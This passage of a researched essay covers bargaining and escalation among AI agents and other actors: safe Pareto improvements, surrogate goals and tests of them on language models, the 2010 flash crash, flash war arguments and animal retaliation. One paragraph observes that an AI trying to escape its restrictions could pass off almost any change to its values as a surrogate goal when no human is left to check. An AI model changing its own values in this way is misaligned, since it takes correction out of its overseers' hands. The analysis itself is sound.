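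The test for identical code is fragile, because an extra space would make two equivalent programs fail it and not cooperate. A program could instead run the other program and copy its move. Two such programs would run each other forever, but a little randomness prevents this. Suppose each program books one table outright 5% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of runs always ends when one of them books one table outright, so both book one table. Against this program, an assistant that always books everything would get 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

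As with conditional disclosure, B has to verify that A is running the published code. B also has to know that the code's output determines what A does. In Clifton's example, two robots make their moves by pressing a button, and a program may return "cooperate" while its robot presses the button for the opposite move.

Current language models don't meet these conditions, and it is hard to predict how they would act in a dispute even from their complete code and weights. Testing a copy gives only statistical evidence. Jensen and colleagues' crisis tests showed how often a model's advice changed when they merely reordered the options. An owner can also add private instructions or replace the model after the inspection.

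Owners can avoid part of the problem by putting the commitment in a short conventional program that both sides can read. For example, once both owners have signed up, a booking service could limit each assistant to one table, even if its model tries to book more. But this works only for actions that the service controls.

### Bargaining as before, with less to lose

Players in chicken may not agree on any improvement, whereas both players in the prisoner's dilemma can easily see which outcome to aim for. A coin toss to decide who yields is worth 2 to each driver, but a driver who is sure that the other will yield expects 4 and will reject the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that a driver has reason to feign such confidence.

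Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that avoid this dispute. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, so the parties don't have to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both have armies, the payoffs are:

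| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same, except that competing demands give each country 1 instead of leading to war. But a country with an army can invade one without, gaining 5 while the other loses 5, so by default both countries arm.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries tell their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before, so they should make the same demands. If they clash, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In the equilibrium where both commissions randomise, each makes a demand a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16, and the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries gain more if clashes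 are more common than that, and lose nothing if clashes never happen.

The pretended loss is necessary because if the commissions treated a clash as harmless, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to win the standoff and get 2 would then reject the arrangement. Each country's instructions must also take effect only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, an armed country could invade an unarmed one.

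The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The second assumption seems reasonable for ideal strategists, but a language model could easily violate it if its answer depends on the order of the options.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) achieves a similar result with programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and the other program can also renegotiate, both programs search for an outcome better than a fight. When A and B both demand 60 hours on the cluster, a fight is worth 35 to each. Settling by a fair draw that uses one hour each is worth an expected 49 to each. The Center on Long-Term Risk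 describes a more elaborate version in which the parties simulate the war and honour the result.

The fallback that AIs agree to through renegotiation can still be violent. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands a 50% say in the values of a successor system. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both use programs that can renegotiate, they make the same demands, but when those demands conflict, they agree that each will try to take over without using such a device.

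### Surrogate goals

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement, called a surrogate goal, makes threats less harmful. An owner makes an agent care about something harmless, so that others will threaten that instead of what the owner values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

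*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent decides how to respond. Bob can make the agent object to Alice burning $100 as strongly as it objects to the advertisements, and Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

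Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, the agent gives in to 30% of threats, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails. Without the surrogate goal, the advertisements cost Bob $700 per threat on average. With the surrogate goal, Alice threatens to burn $100 instead. She still gets her way 30% of the time and still spends $100 the rest of the time, but Bob loses nothing when she burns the money. To give Alice a reason to switch to this threat, the agent could respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to buy $100 worth of advertisements.

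The surrogate goal has to be unrelated to what the owner values. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) gives "prevent murder" as a bad example, because a death threat would target both the surrogate goal and the person who adopted it. Even if the goal is unrelated, a threatener might threaten both it and what the owner values to increase the pressure. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other, which makes it hard to set the right exchange rate between the two kinds.

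Clifton raises the possibility that an agent that truly cares about its surrogate goal might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and so on. Each new goal has to be slightly more tempting to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up conceding much more than its owner intended.

Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to threats. This might stop Alice from making them, but if she had already bound herself to carry out her threat, Bob would suffer the full harm. The commitment would also leave Alice worse off, so she has more reason to resist it than to resist a surrogate goal, which doesn't reduce her chance of success.

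### Whether safer bargaining encourages threats

People may take more risks when failure does less harm. Suppose A can demand 50 hours on the cluster, which B will certainly accept, or 60, which B might refuse. If a refusal leads to a fight worth 35 hours to A, demanding 60 is better for A only if B is more than 60% likely to accept. If a refusal leads instead to a draw worth 49 hours to A, demanding 60 is better whenever B is more than about 9% likely to accept. So B would be unwise to agree to the draw unless it knew that A would not demand more as a result.

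DiGiovanni considers two ways to state that condition. Under "participation independence", A makes the same demand whether or not B joins the arrangement. A could satisfy this by demanding 60 from everyone because it expects most rivals to join, even if it would have demanded only 50 from a rival it knew would refuse. "Foreknowledge independence" rules this out too. Researchers haven't settled which condition B should insist on. Either way, B may need to verify what A would have done in a situation that never occurred, which is harder than verifying what A does.

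Giving an agent a surrogate goal before anyone sets its demands may help, because the agent then has something to lose from a clash and so has reason to be moderate. But an owner who sets the demands afterwards, knowing that a clash will be harmless, has no such reason.

Surrogate goals can also unintentionally encourage threats. An advertising campaign against Bob might expose Alice to a lawsuit or put off her own customers, but burning her own money would not. If Bob's agent compares only the dollar amounts, Alice can apply the same pressure at less risk to herself, so she may make more threats.

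### Who has to take part

Both countries have to adopt the arrangement in the desert example, but sometimes one party can act alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, which one of them manages. The other robot is tempted to steal, so the manager restricts its access, which slows them both down. If the other robot's owner binds it not to steal, the manager can relax the restrictions without making any commitment. The owner also adjusts how that robot values the possible results, so that the robots' choice of projects doesn't change.

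Likewise, only the target has to adopt a surrogate goal, but the threatener must believe that the target has adopted it. If Alice suspects that Bob's agent doesn't really care about burned money, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards, which requires less transparency than reading code in advance. Others can check a promise not to raise an army, but not a promise to treat a harmless clash as if it were a war, because they can't observe how a commission values an outcome.

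Even when both parties can renegotiate, each has to prefer doing so. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain assumptions, parties with mutually transparent programs will each choose to renegotiate, and none will end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. If both demanded 60, each would get at least 40 instead of the 35 it could expect from a fight.

A fallback of exactly 40 hours each leaves 20 hours unused so that a rival that refuses A's demand gets no more than it would have got by conceding. It also reduces the temptation to ask for more. Demanding 60 hours instead of 50 is now worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50% likely to accept, compared with 9% when the fallback was a draw.

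The proof assumes that the parties commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and don't expect those who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against those who agree to it. DiGiovanni thinks the last assumption can be challenged. An agent might use a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone willing to renegotiate, because it fears that a more discriminating rule would let others exploit it.

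### Agreeing on which improvement to use

There may be many ways to make a clash less harmful, and the parties can disagree about which to use, just as they disagreed about the original prize. If A thinks it would win 70% of fights, it may want a lottery with those odds, while B insists on even odds. If they can't agree, they fight. The renegotiating programs partly avoid this problem by accepting a range of fallbacks instead of a single one. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives a less technical account of the result.

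Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often safe improvements exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. When owners could only change the moves and payoffs that their representatives considered, as in the desert example, a safe improvement existed in 6% of the games. The figure rose to 46% when the players could play a substitute game with no stakes of its own and commit to actions and payments based on its result. However, in 71% of the games where this method worked, only one player could gain. Allowing payments also created more ways to divide the gains, which gave the players more to argue about. Real disputes aren't random games, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

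Two rivals can sometimes avoid the damage of a fight, and both gain, by agreeing to pay an outsider whenever they would have fought. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. Instead of driving, they write down their moves. If both write "dare", they avoid the crash and share 6, but pay an outsider 24, which leaves each with −9 as before. They sell the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, both do so one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers face the same choice as before, but they never crash and each gains 1/3 from the sale. This works only if money can make up for the loss and the buyer can't influence the drivers.

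### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can carry out a surrogate goal. They had GPT-4 generate scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, which left 101. Each scenario contained an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to give in or refuse. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and checked whether the model gave in to money-burning threats as often as it had originally given in to ordinary ones.

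Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) brought the two rates closest together. A three-step procedure did nearly as well. Using a separate prompt for each step, the model checked whether the message contained a threat to burn money, rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version. The final prompt didn't include the original threat, so the model couldn't dismiss it as harmless.

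The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, which suggests that the trained model had begun to protect money for its own sake. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so the procedure produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

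These models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions against this before they could test anything else. The experiment had no live opponent, so it shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe the model does so or switch to the harmless threat. An opponent might find the three-step procedure more convincing, because the ordinary code that connects its prompts is easier to inspect than a model's training.

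In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether they understand safe Pareto improvements when given an explanation. DiGiovanni reports that models have so far been mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material. The group also plans to study when agents would choose to take part, assess which parts of this research AI can do, and persuade AI companies not to accidentally rule out these methods.

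DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not certain enough to rely on this. A rule forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval could prevent it. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. But a system trying to escape its restrictions could describe almost any change as a surrogate goal, and no human would be there to check.

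## Fast machines and runaway escalation in markets and war

Even an owner who is ready to step in may be too late if agents act faster than people can follow. When each agent's response triggers another from its rival, the exchange may end before either owner notices it.

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon ran a loop of this kind slowly enough for a biologist to record it. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a colleague tried to buy an out-of-print work on fruit flies. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

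Both sellers were using pricing programs. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen suspects that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the other copy if anyone placed an order. Because 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.27, both prices rose by about 27% a day. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93. Then someone noticed, and the first seller's price fell to $106.23.

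### When a loop grows and when it dies out

Suppose A always responds with *a* times B's last action, and B with *b* times A's. Each full round multiplies both sides' actions by *ab*. The loop grows if *ab* is above 1, dies out if it is below 1 and stays level if it is exactly 1. The loop can grow even if only one side overreacts. The first bookseller always priced below its rival, but the second seller's markup more than offset that discount.

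On a shared server, A's agent might cancel three jobs for every two it loses, while B's cancels four for every five it loses. Each round of cancellations is then 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the size of the last, so the fight grows. If B's agent cancels only three for every five, the multiplier is 0.9 and the fight shrinks, but it can still do a lot of damage before it ends. If A starts by cancelling 10 jobs, it will cancel about 100 in total, and B about 60.

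If the product is large enough for the loop to grow, whether an owner can stop it depends on how long each round lasts. With a product of 1.2, actions grow a thousandfold in 38 rounds. That takes more than five weeks if a round lasts a day, as it did for the booksellers, but less than four seconds if a round lasts a tenth of a second.

Adding agents can make a conflict escalate when it would otherwise have died out, even if no agent becomes more aggressive. Suppose each agent responds with 0.4 times the combined actions of all the others. With three agents, each one faces two others, so every round multiplies the level of conflict by 0.8 and it dies out. Adding a fourth agent raises the multiplier to 1.2, so the conflict grows each round.

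A fixed limit stops the growth whatever the product is. Eisen points out that neither bookseller's program checked whether its prices made sense. A maximum price of $200 in either program would have ended the spiral.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

A much larger and faster collapse hit American financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. It centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Each contract was worth about $50,000 that week.

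Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline and adds an analysis of every E-mini trade that day. All times below are in New York time.

At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already volatile and buyers were growing scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a large holding of shares. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought some of the first contracts. Other traders bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

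Over the next 13 minutes, the program sold about 35,000 contracts as the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In the last moments, the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate for CME.

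At that point, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and there were few buyers for these orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most securities had recovered too.

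### The dispute over the cause

The commentary *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains how the official account suggests a feedback loop. The fund's sales raised trading volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose.

Since the program sold 9% of recent volume, the loop could grow by itself only if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 contracts' worth of trading. Fast traders can generate a lot of volume by passing the same contract around. But other people were also selling, so the program would have sped up even if its own sales had not affected volume.

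Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they had to resell most of what they bought. The high-frequency firms among them traded during the crash as they had on the three previous days. From one second to the next, they tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. The slower market makers normally did the opposite, which steadies prices, but their pattern changed during the crash. The fast programs apparently didn't need to malfunction for the market to collapse, so an owner who had tested one on an ordinary day would have learned little about its part in a crash.

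CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on the fund. It said that the fund made less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. This fits the official figures, which imply that the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell after the low. If the fund's selling alone had been enough to cause the crash, it is hard to see how the market could have recovered while the fund kept selling.

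CME had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but the figures make it unlikely that the fund acted alone. The fund could still have started the fall, because in a feedback loop the party that starts it may do only a small part of the later selling. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen, who argue that the usual trading link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down.

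Almost five years later, police in London arrested another suspect, the trader Navinder Singh Sarao. He had practised spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how his program kept four to six very large sell orders slightly above the best price on offer. The program moved these orders as the market moved, making over 81,000 changes on the day of the crash. At their height, they made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders, so other traders saw far more selling pressure than existed.

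Sarao admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, but his program's orders were gone by 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The court also found that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, and the other days did not end in a comparable crash. His orders probably made the market more fragile, but they can't be the whole explanation.

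The court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million. He had already spent four months in jail when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, taking into account his help in catching other market cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

### Why five seconds were enough

CME had built the automatic halt to stop chains of stop-loss orders, in which one order pushes the price low enough to set off the next. For the E-mini, trading paused when these orders would have moved the price by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new opening price by auction, as it does at the beginning of each day.

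A pause makes one round of the loop much longer without weakening anyone's response. If every trader had left the same orders in place, the fall would have resumed five seconds later. The pause could help only by giving new buyers time to arrive. CME credits it with the recovery, and the timing supports this, but one crash isn't enough to show what would have happened without a pause.

The halt covered only the E-mini, and CME urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits in other markets. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a later system that also gives traders a few seconds to adjust their orders. Economists have proposed auctions at fixed intervals to end the race for trading speed. Both the halts and the auctions depend on an exchange that can make everyone wait, and two armies have no such exchange between them.

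### The argument for a flash war

Some researchers fear a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a clash before anyone can intervene. The defence analyst Paul Scharre helped popularise the idea, and the researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in 2017. Each side's weapons respond to the other's, but neither side can test how they will interact, because rivals don't share their military software. A small incident, such as a misread manoeuvre, could then start a cycle of escalation that nobody designed.

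Competition also encourages states to give machines more control than they would like, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2021, Michael Horowitz and Scharre note that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans speak of "hyperwar". They warn that people might lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war.

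Keeping a person involved doesn't necessarily solve this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) sets out a common distinction between weapons with a human "in the loop", who selects and engages each target, and a human "on the loop", who supervises a machine that does both. A supervisor can stop an escalation loop that runs at one round a day, but can do very little when 38 rounds take four seconds.

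Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, describes several ways fast autonomous weapons could make a crisis between the United States and Russia more dangerous. Their mere presence may make each side fear a sudden defeat and want to strike first. Once fighting starts, there may be too little time for diplomacy. Russia might also mistake a conventional attack for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. In Laird's example, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invading army from the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same kinds of systems, so its leaders might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still can.

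Laird's last point is that a commander who reduces attacks may be offering a pause, but a weapon programmed to exploit every opening might respond by attacking harder. Suppose one side responds with 0.8 times the force used against it and the other with 1.5 times, so each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2. If the first side cuts its response to 0.5, that multiplier should fall to 0.75 and the fight should shrink. But if the other side's weapons exploit the cut by raising their response to 2.5, the multiplier becomes 1.25, and the fight grows faster than before.

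### Wargames with autonomous weapons

Direct evidence about such clashes is scarce, so researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory 2020 RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, included a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Players also set their machines to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This can work against a human opponent who understands the signal, like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. But RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, in a discussion of the wargame, adds that people and machines will have to deter each other, and machines will have to deter other machines.

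*Algorithmic Stability*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes a different set of games with a more reassuring result. In 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played leaders whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI; the other did not know. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the organisers had scripted so that it escalated in every round.

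In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly, and over 60% of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and economic measures. Many looked for ways to slow the crisis. CSIS argues that earlier warnings about AI and escalation relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames that weren't designed to test them.

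The criticism of earlier work is fair, but these games don't test the flash war argument either. The players had time to talk, and the rival followed a script, so neither side's response could speed up the other's. The sample was also so small that, if the groups were about equal in size, a choice made by 5 players in one group and 10 in the other could easily have been due to chance. The players who knew nothing about the rival's AI reported more concern about it and wanted more diplomatic contact.

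### Slower machines, cheaper losses and the choice to hold back

CSIS expects senior leaders to keep control of the most important decisions. States could also limit their own weapons, and one side can stop an escalation loop from growing without the other's agreement. If a rival's weapons always respond with 1.5 times the force used against them, the exchange will shrink as long as the state responds with less than two-thirds of the force it receives. The state could also let machines defend themselves up to a fixed level and require a commander's approval for anything beyond that.

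This kind of restraint is risky, since a slower or weaker response may lose the battle. But in a CNAS wargame that Breaking Defense reported, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused or cheated, because they thought this was the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation. Existing rules fit uncrewed ships poorly, since some require precautions such as a lookout, which a ship without a crew can't have.

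Losing a robot puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to retaliate but called off the strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. However, that decision took hours, and a weapon programmed to return fire would not have taken those deaths into account unless its designers had programmed it to.

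The same low price can make an attack more tempting. Suppose an attacker holds back only if the chance of retaliation is above 25%, as in the earlier example. If it expects retaliation after 60% of attacks on a crewed ship but only 20% on a drone, it will leave the ship alone and attack the drone. RAND likewise concluded that crewed systems may deter better, but found that allies and rivals may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment.

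Less serious losses may therefore lead to more small clashes while making each one less likely to escalate. Whether that is safer overall depends partly on how many of those clashes happen near something vital to a state, such as the radars that warn it of a nuclear attack.

### Drones against drones

Drones already fight one another in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In 2025, Ukraine began using large numbers of small interceptor drones that ram Russian attack drones or explode next to them. A pilot usually steers the interceptor towards its target, though on some models software can take over for the final approach.

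Fully autonomous attacks appear to be much rarer. Activists cited by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed forces have used drones that strike targets independently in a few instances, but not widely. Such claims are hard to check because a drone looks much the same from the ground whether a pilot or a program chose its target, and a software update can change which one chooses.

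Even a fully autonomous interceptor wouldn't necessarily start a runaway loop. An attack drone heading for a power station normally responds to an interceptor only by trying to get past it, and the exchange ends when one of them is destroyed. The flash war argument depends on weapons that respond to an attack by striking something else, such as the launcher it came from. The danger would grow if armies connected their interceptors to systems that return fire automatically.

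### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to work out the elements of a possible accord within two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

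Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries make decisions by consensus. Any one of them can block an agreement, so the states with the most advanced weapons can limit what the rules will cover. A requirement for human control might also do little to prevent runaway escalation if a supervisor with no time to act would satisfy it. A rule that made weapons wait before widening an attack would address the problem more directly, but rivals would find it hard to verify because the delay would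 be set in software.

States can agree on norms without waiting for all 128. CNAS (2024), which proposes measures to prevent dangerous incidents between American and Chinese uncrewed systems, points out that two countries may find it easier to agree on norms by themselves. Groups of like-minded states could also adopt them first and influence others later.

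## Retaliation and rivalry among living agents

Fights between animals of the same species rarely end in serious injury. In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx has such long, backward-pointing horns that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

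Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species, since many animals would otherwise be injured. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, objected that natural selection works mainly through individuals. A snake that used its fangs might win more mates and leave more offspring, so biting should spread even if it harmed the species. They looked for a way that restraint could benefit the individual animal.

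### Hawks and doves

The simplest version of their answer is the hawk–dove model. Maynard Smith invented it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, as he recalled in an interview for Web of Stories. The model is the game of chicken played by a whole population. Hawks fight until they win or suffer an injury. Doves only display, and they retreat from hawks.

Suppose winning the prize adds 4 offspring and an injury subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 10, averaging −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 4 and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, each wins half the time, averaging 2.

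If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 4 − 7*h* and a dove's is 2 − 2*h*. These are equal when 40% are hawks. At 30%, hawks average 1.9 and doves 1.4, so hawks leave more offspring and become more common. At 50%, hawks average 0.5 and doves 1, so hawks become rarer. The share of hawks returns to 40% although no animal knows the payoffs or intends to show restraint.

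Each animal gets 1.2 on average at this balance, less than the 2 it would get in a population of doves. But a lone hawk among doves would get 4, so a population of doves doesn't last. More dangerous weapons raise the average payoff because they make hawks rarer. If the loss from an injury is 20, the share of hawks falls to 20%, fights between hawks fall from 16% of contests to 4%, and the average payoff rises to 1.6. If the loss from an injury is less than the value of the prize, hawks take over completely.

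Animals can do better with a convention, such as fighting for a territory they already hold and retreating from one they have just entered. Two animals that follow this rule never fight each other, and each gets 2 on average. A hawk among them would get 0.5 and a dove 1, so the rule persists once it is common. Software agents could apply the same rule to a shared machine, but they would have to agree on who held it first. In Anthropic's backend experiment, each agent saw its own work disappear and could have believed it was the rightful holder.

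### How retaliation protects restraint

The 1973 paper used a more detailed simulation, in which animals could change tactics during a fight. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for being seriously injured. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. The retaliator, one of the five, used harmless tactics until its opponent made a dangerous move, then made one in return.

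In a population of retaliators, a retaliator averaged 29 points and a hawk lost 18, so hawks could not spread. A "mouse", which never fights dangerously and flees from any animal that does, also averaged 29, because nobody attacked it. Mice can therefore become more common by chance. Once they make up more than 7% of the population, an animal gains by attacking occasionally to see whether its opponent fights back. Retaliation is not quite stable by the strict definition later in the same paper, although hawks still can't take over.

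Two changes to the numbers made hawks successful. If each dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing serious injury, the victim rarely gets to retaliate, so striking first is better. Hawks also win if retreating unhurt is as bad as an injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life. GPT-5.2 was in a similar position on the last turn of Payne's nuclear game.

Maynard Smith and Price also noticed that fleeing is the best response to a hawk, so an animal can gain by appearing uncontrollably angry. If many animals bluff, others learn to ignore the display, and only a signal that is hard to fake still works. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that musth in male elephants is such a signal. Musth is a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the male's face, and other elephants avoid him.

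Contests can be wasteful even when neither animal can hurt the other. The one that persists longer wins, but both lose time and energy until one gives up. If every animal waited the same fixed time, one that waited slightly longer would always win, so the stable strategy is to wait a random time, usually short but occasionally very long. For a prize worth 4, each animal loses 2 on average, so together they use up the entire prize. Two rivals in the raffle-like contest described earlier use up only half of it.

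### Bacteria that strike back

Many bacteria carry a weapon called the type VI secretion system, which works like a spring-loaded needle and injects toxins into neighbouring cells. Some species, including the cholera bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*, fire it in random directions, but *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* fires mainly after another cell has hit it.

Basler, Ho and Mekalanos (2013), in *Tit-for-tat*, found that *P. aeruginosa* killed far more *V. cholerae* and *Acinetobacter baylyi* cells when those species were using their own needles. Their data suggest that *P. aeruginosa* assembles its needle at the point where the attack struck. According to the review *The Type VI Secretion System*, *P. aeruginosa* generally leaves bacteria alone if they lack a working needle.

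A cell that fires only when attacked always fires second, so it is not obvious why this behaviour evolved. In *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020) simulated colonies of cells that grew and fought until their food ran out. Cells that fired back once per hit usually lost to cells that fired at random, especially in crowded colonies. Cells that fired back twice per hit beat random attackers at every firing rate and density simulated.

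Firing back twice can win a duel that firing back once would lose. Suppose two hits kill a cell and every needle hits its target. After the attacker's first hit, a retaliator that fires back once dies from the attacker's next shot, but one that fires back twice kills the attacker before it can fire again. This works only if the retaliator survives the first hit. In the simulations, firing back twice was no better than firing back once when a single hit was fatal.

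Retaliators also aim their needles, whereas random attackers mostly miss. Retaliators save resources, too, by not firing when nobody is attacking. Smith and colleagues compared these advantages by removing them one at a time. Retaliators that fired in random directions lost unless needles required very large amounts of resources. Those that aimed but used as many resources as random attackers still won.

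The model predicted that *P. aeruginosa* would fire more than once per attack, which nobody had checked. Under the microscope, *P. aeruginosa* fired between one and six times from the same site within five minutes, with a median of two. *V. cholerae* never fired repeatedly from one site. These results support the model but don't prove that repeated firing evolved for the reason proposed in it. *P. aeruginosa* was also the only species known to retaliate this way.

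An unarmed strain can outgrow strong retaliators because it never provokes them and doesn't have to maintain a weapon. Under some conditions, the three strategies form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which random attackers beat unarmed cells, retaliators beat random attackers, and unarmed cells beat retaliators.

### Retaliation is not yet deterrence

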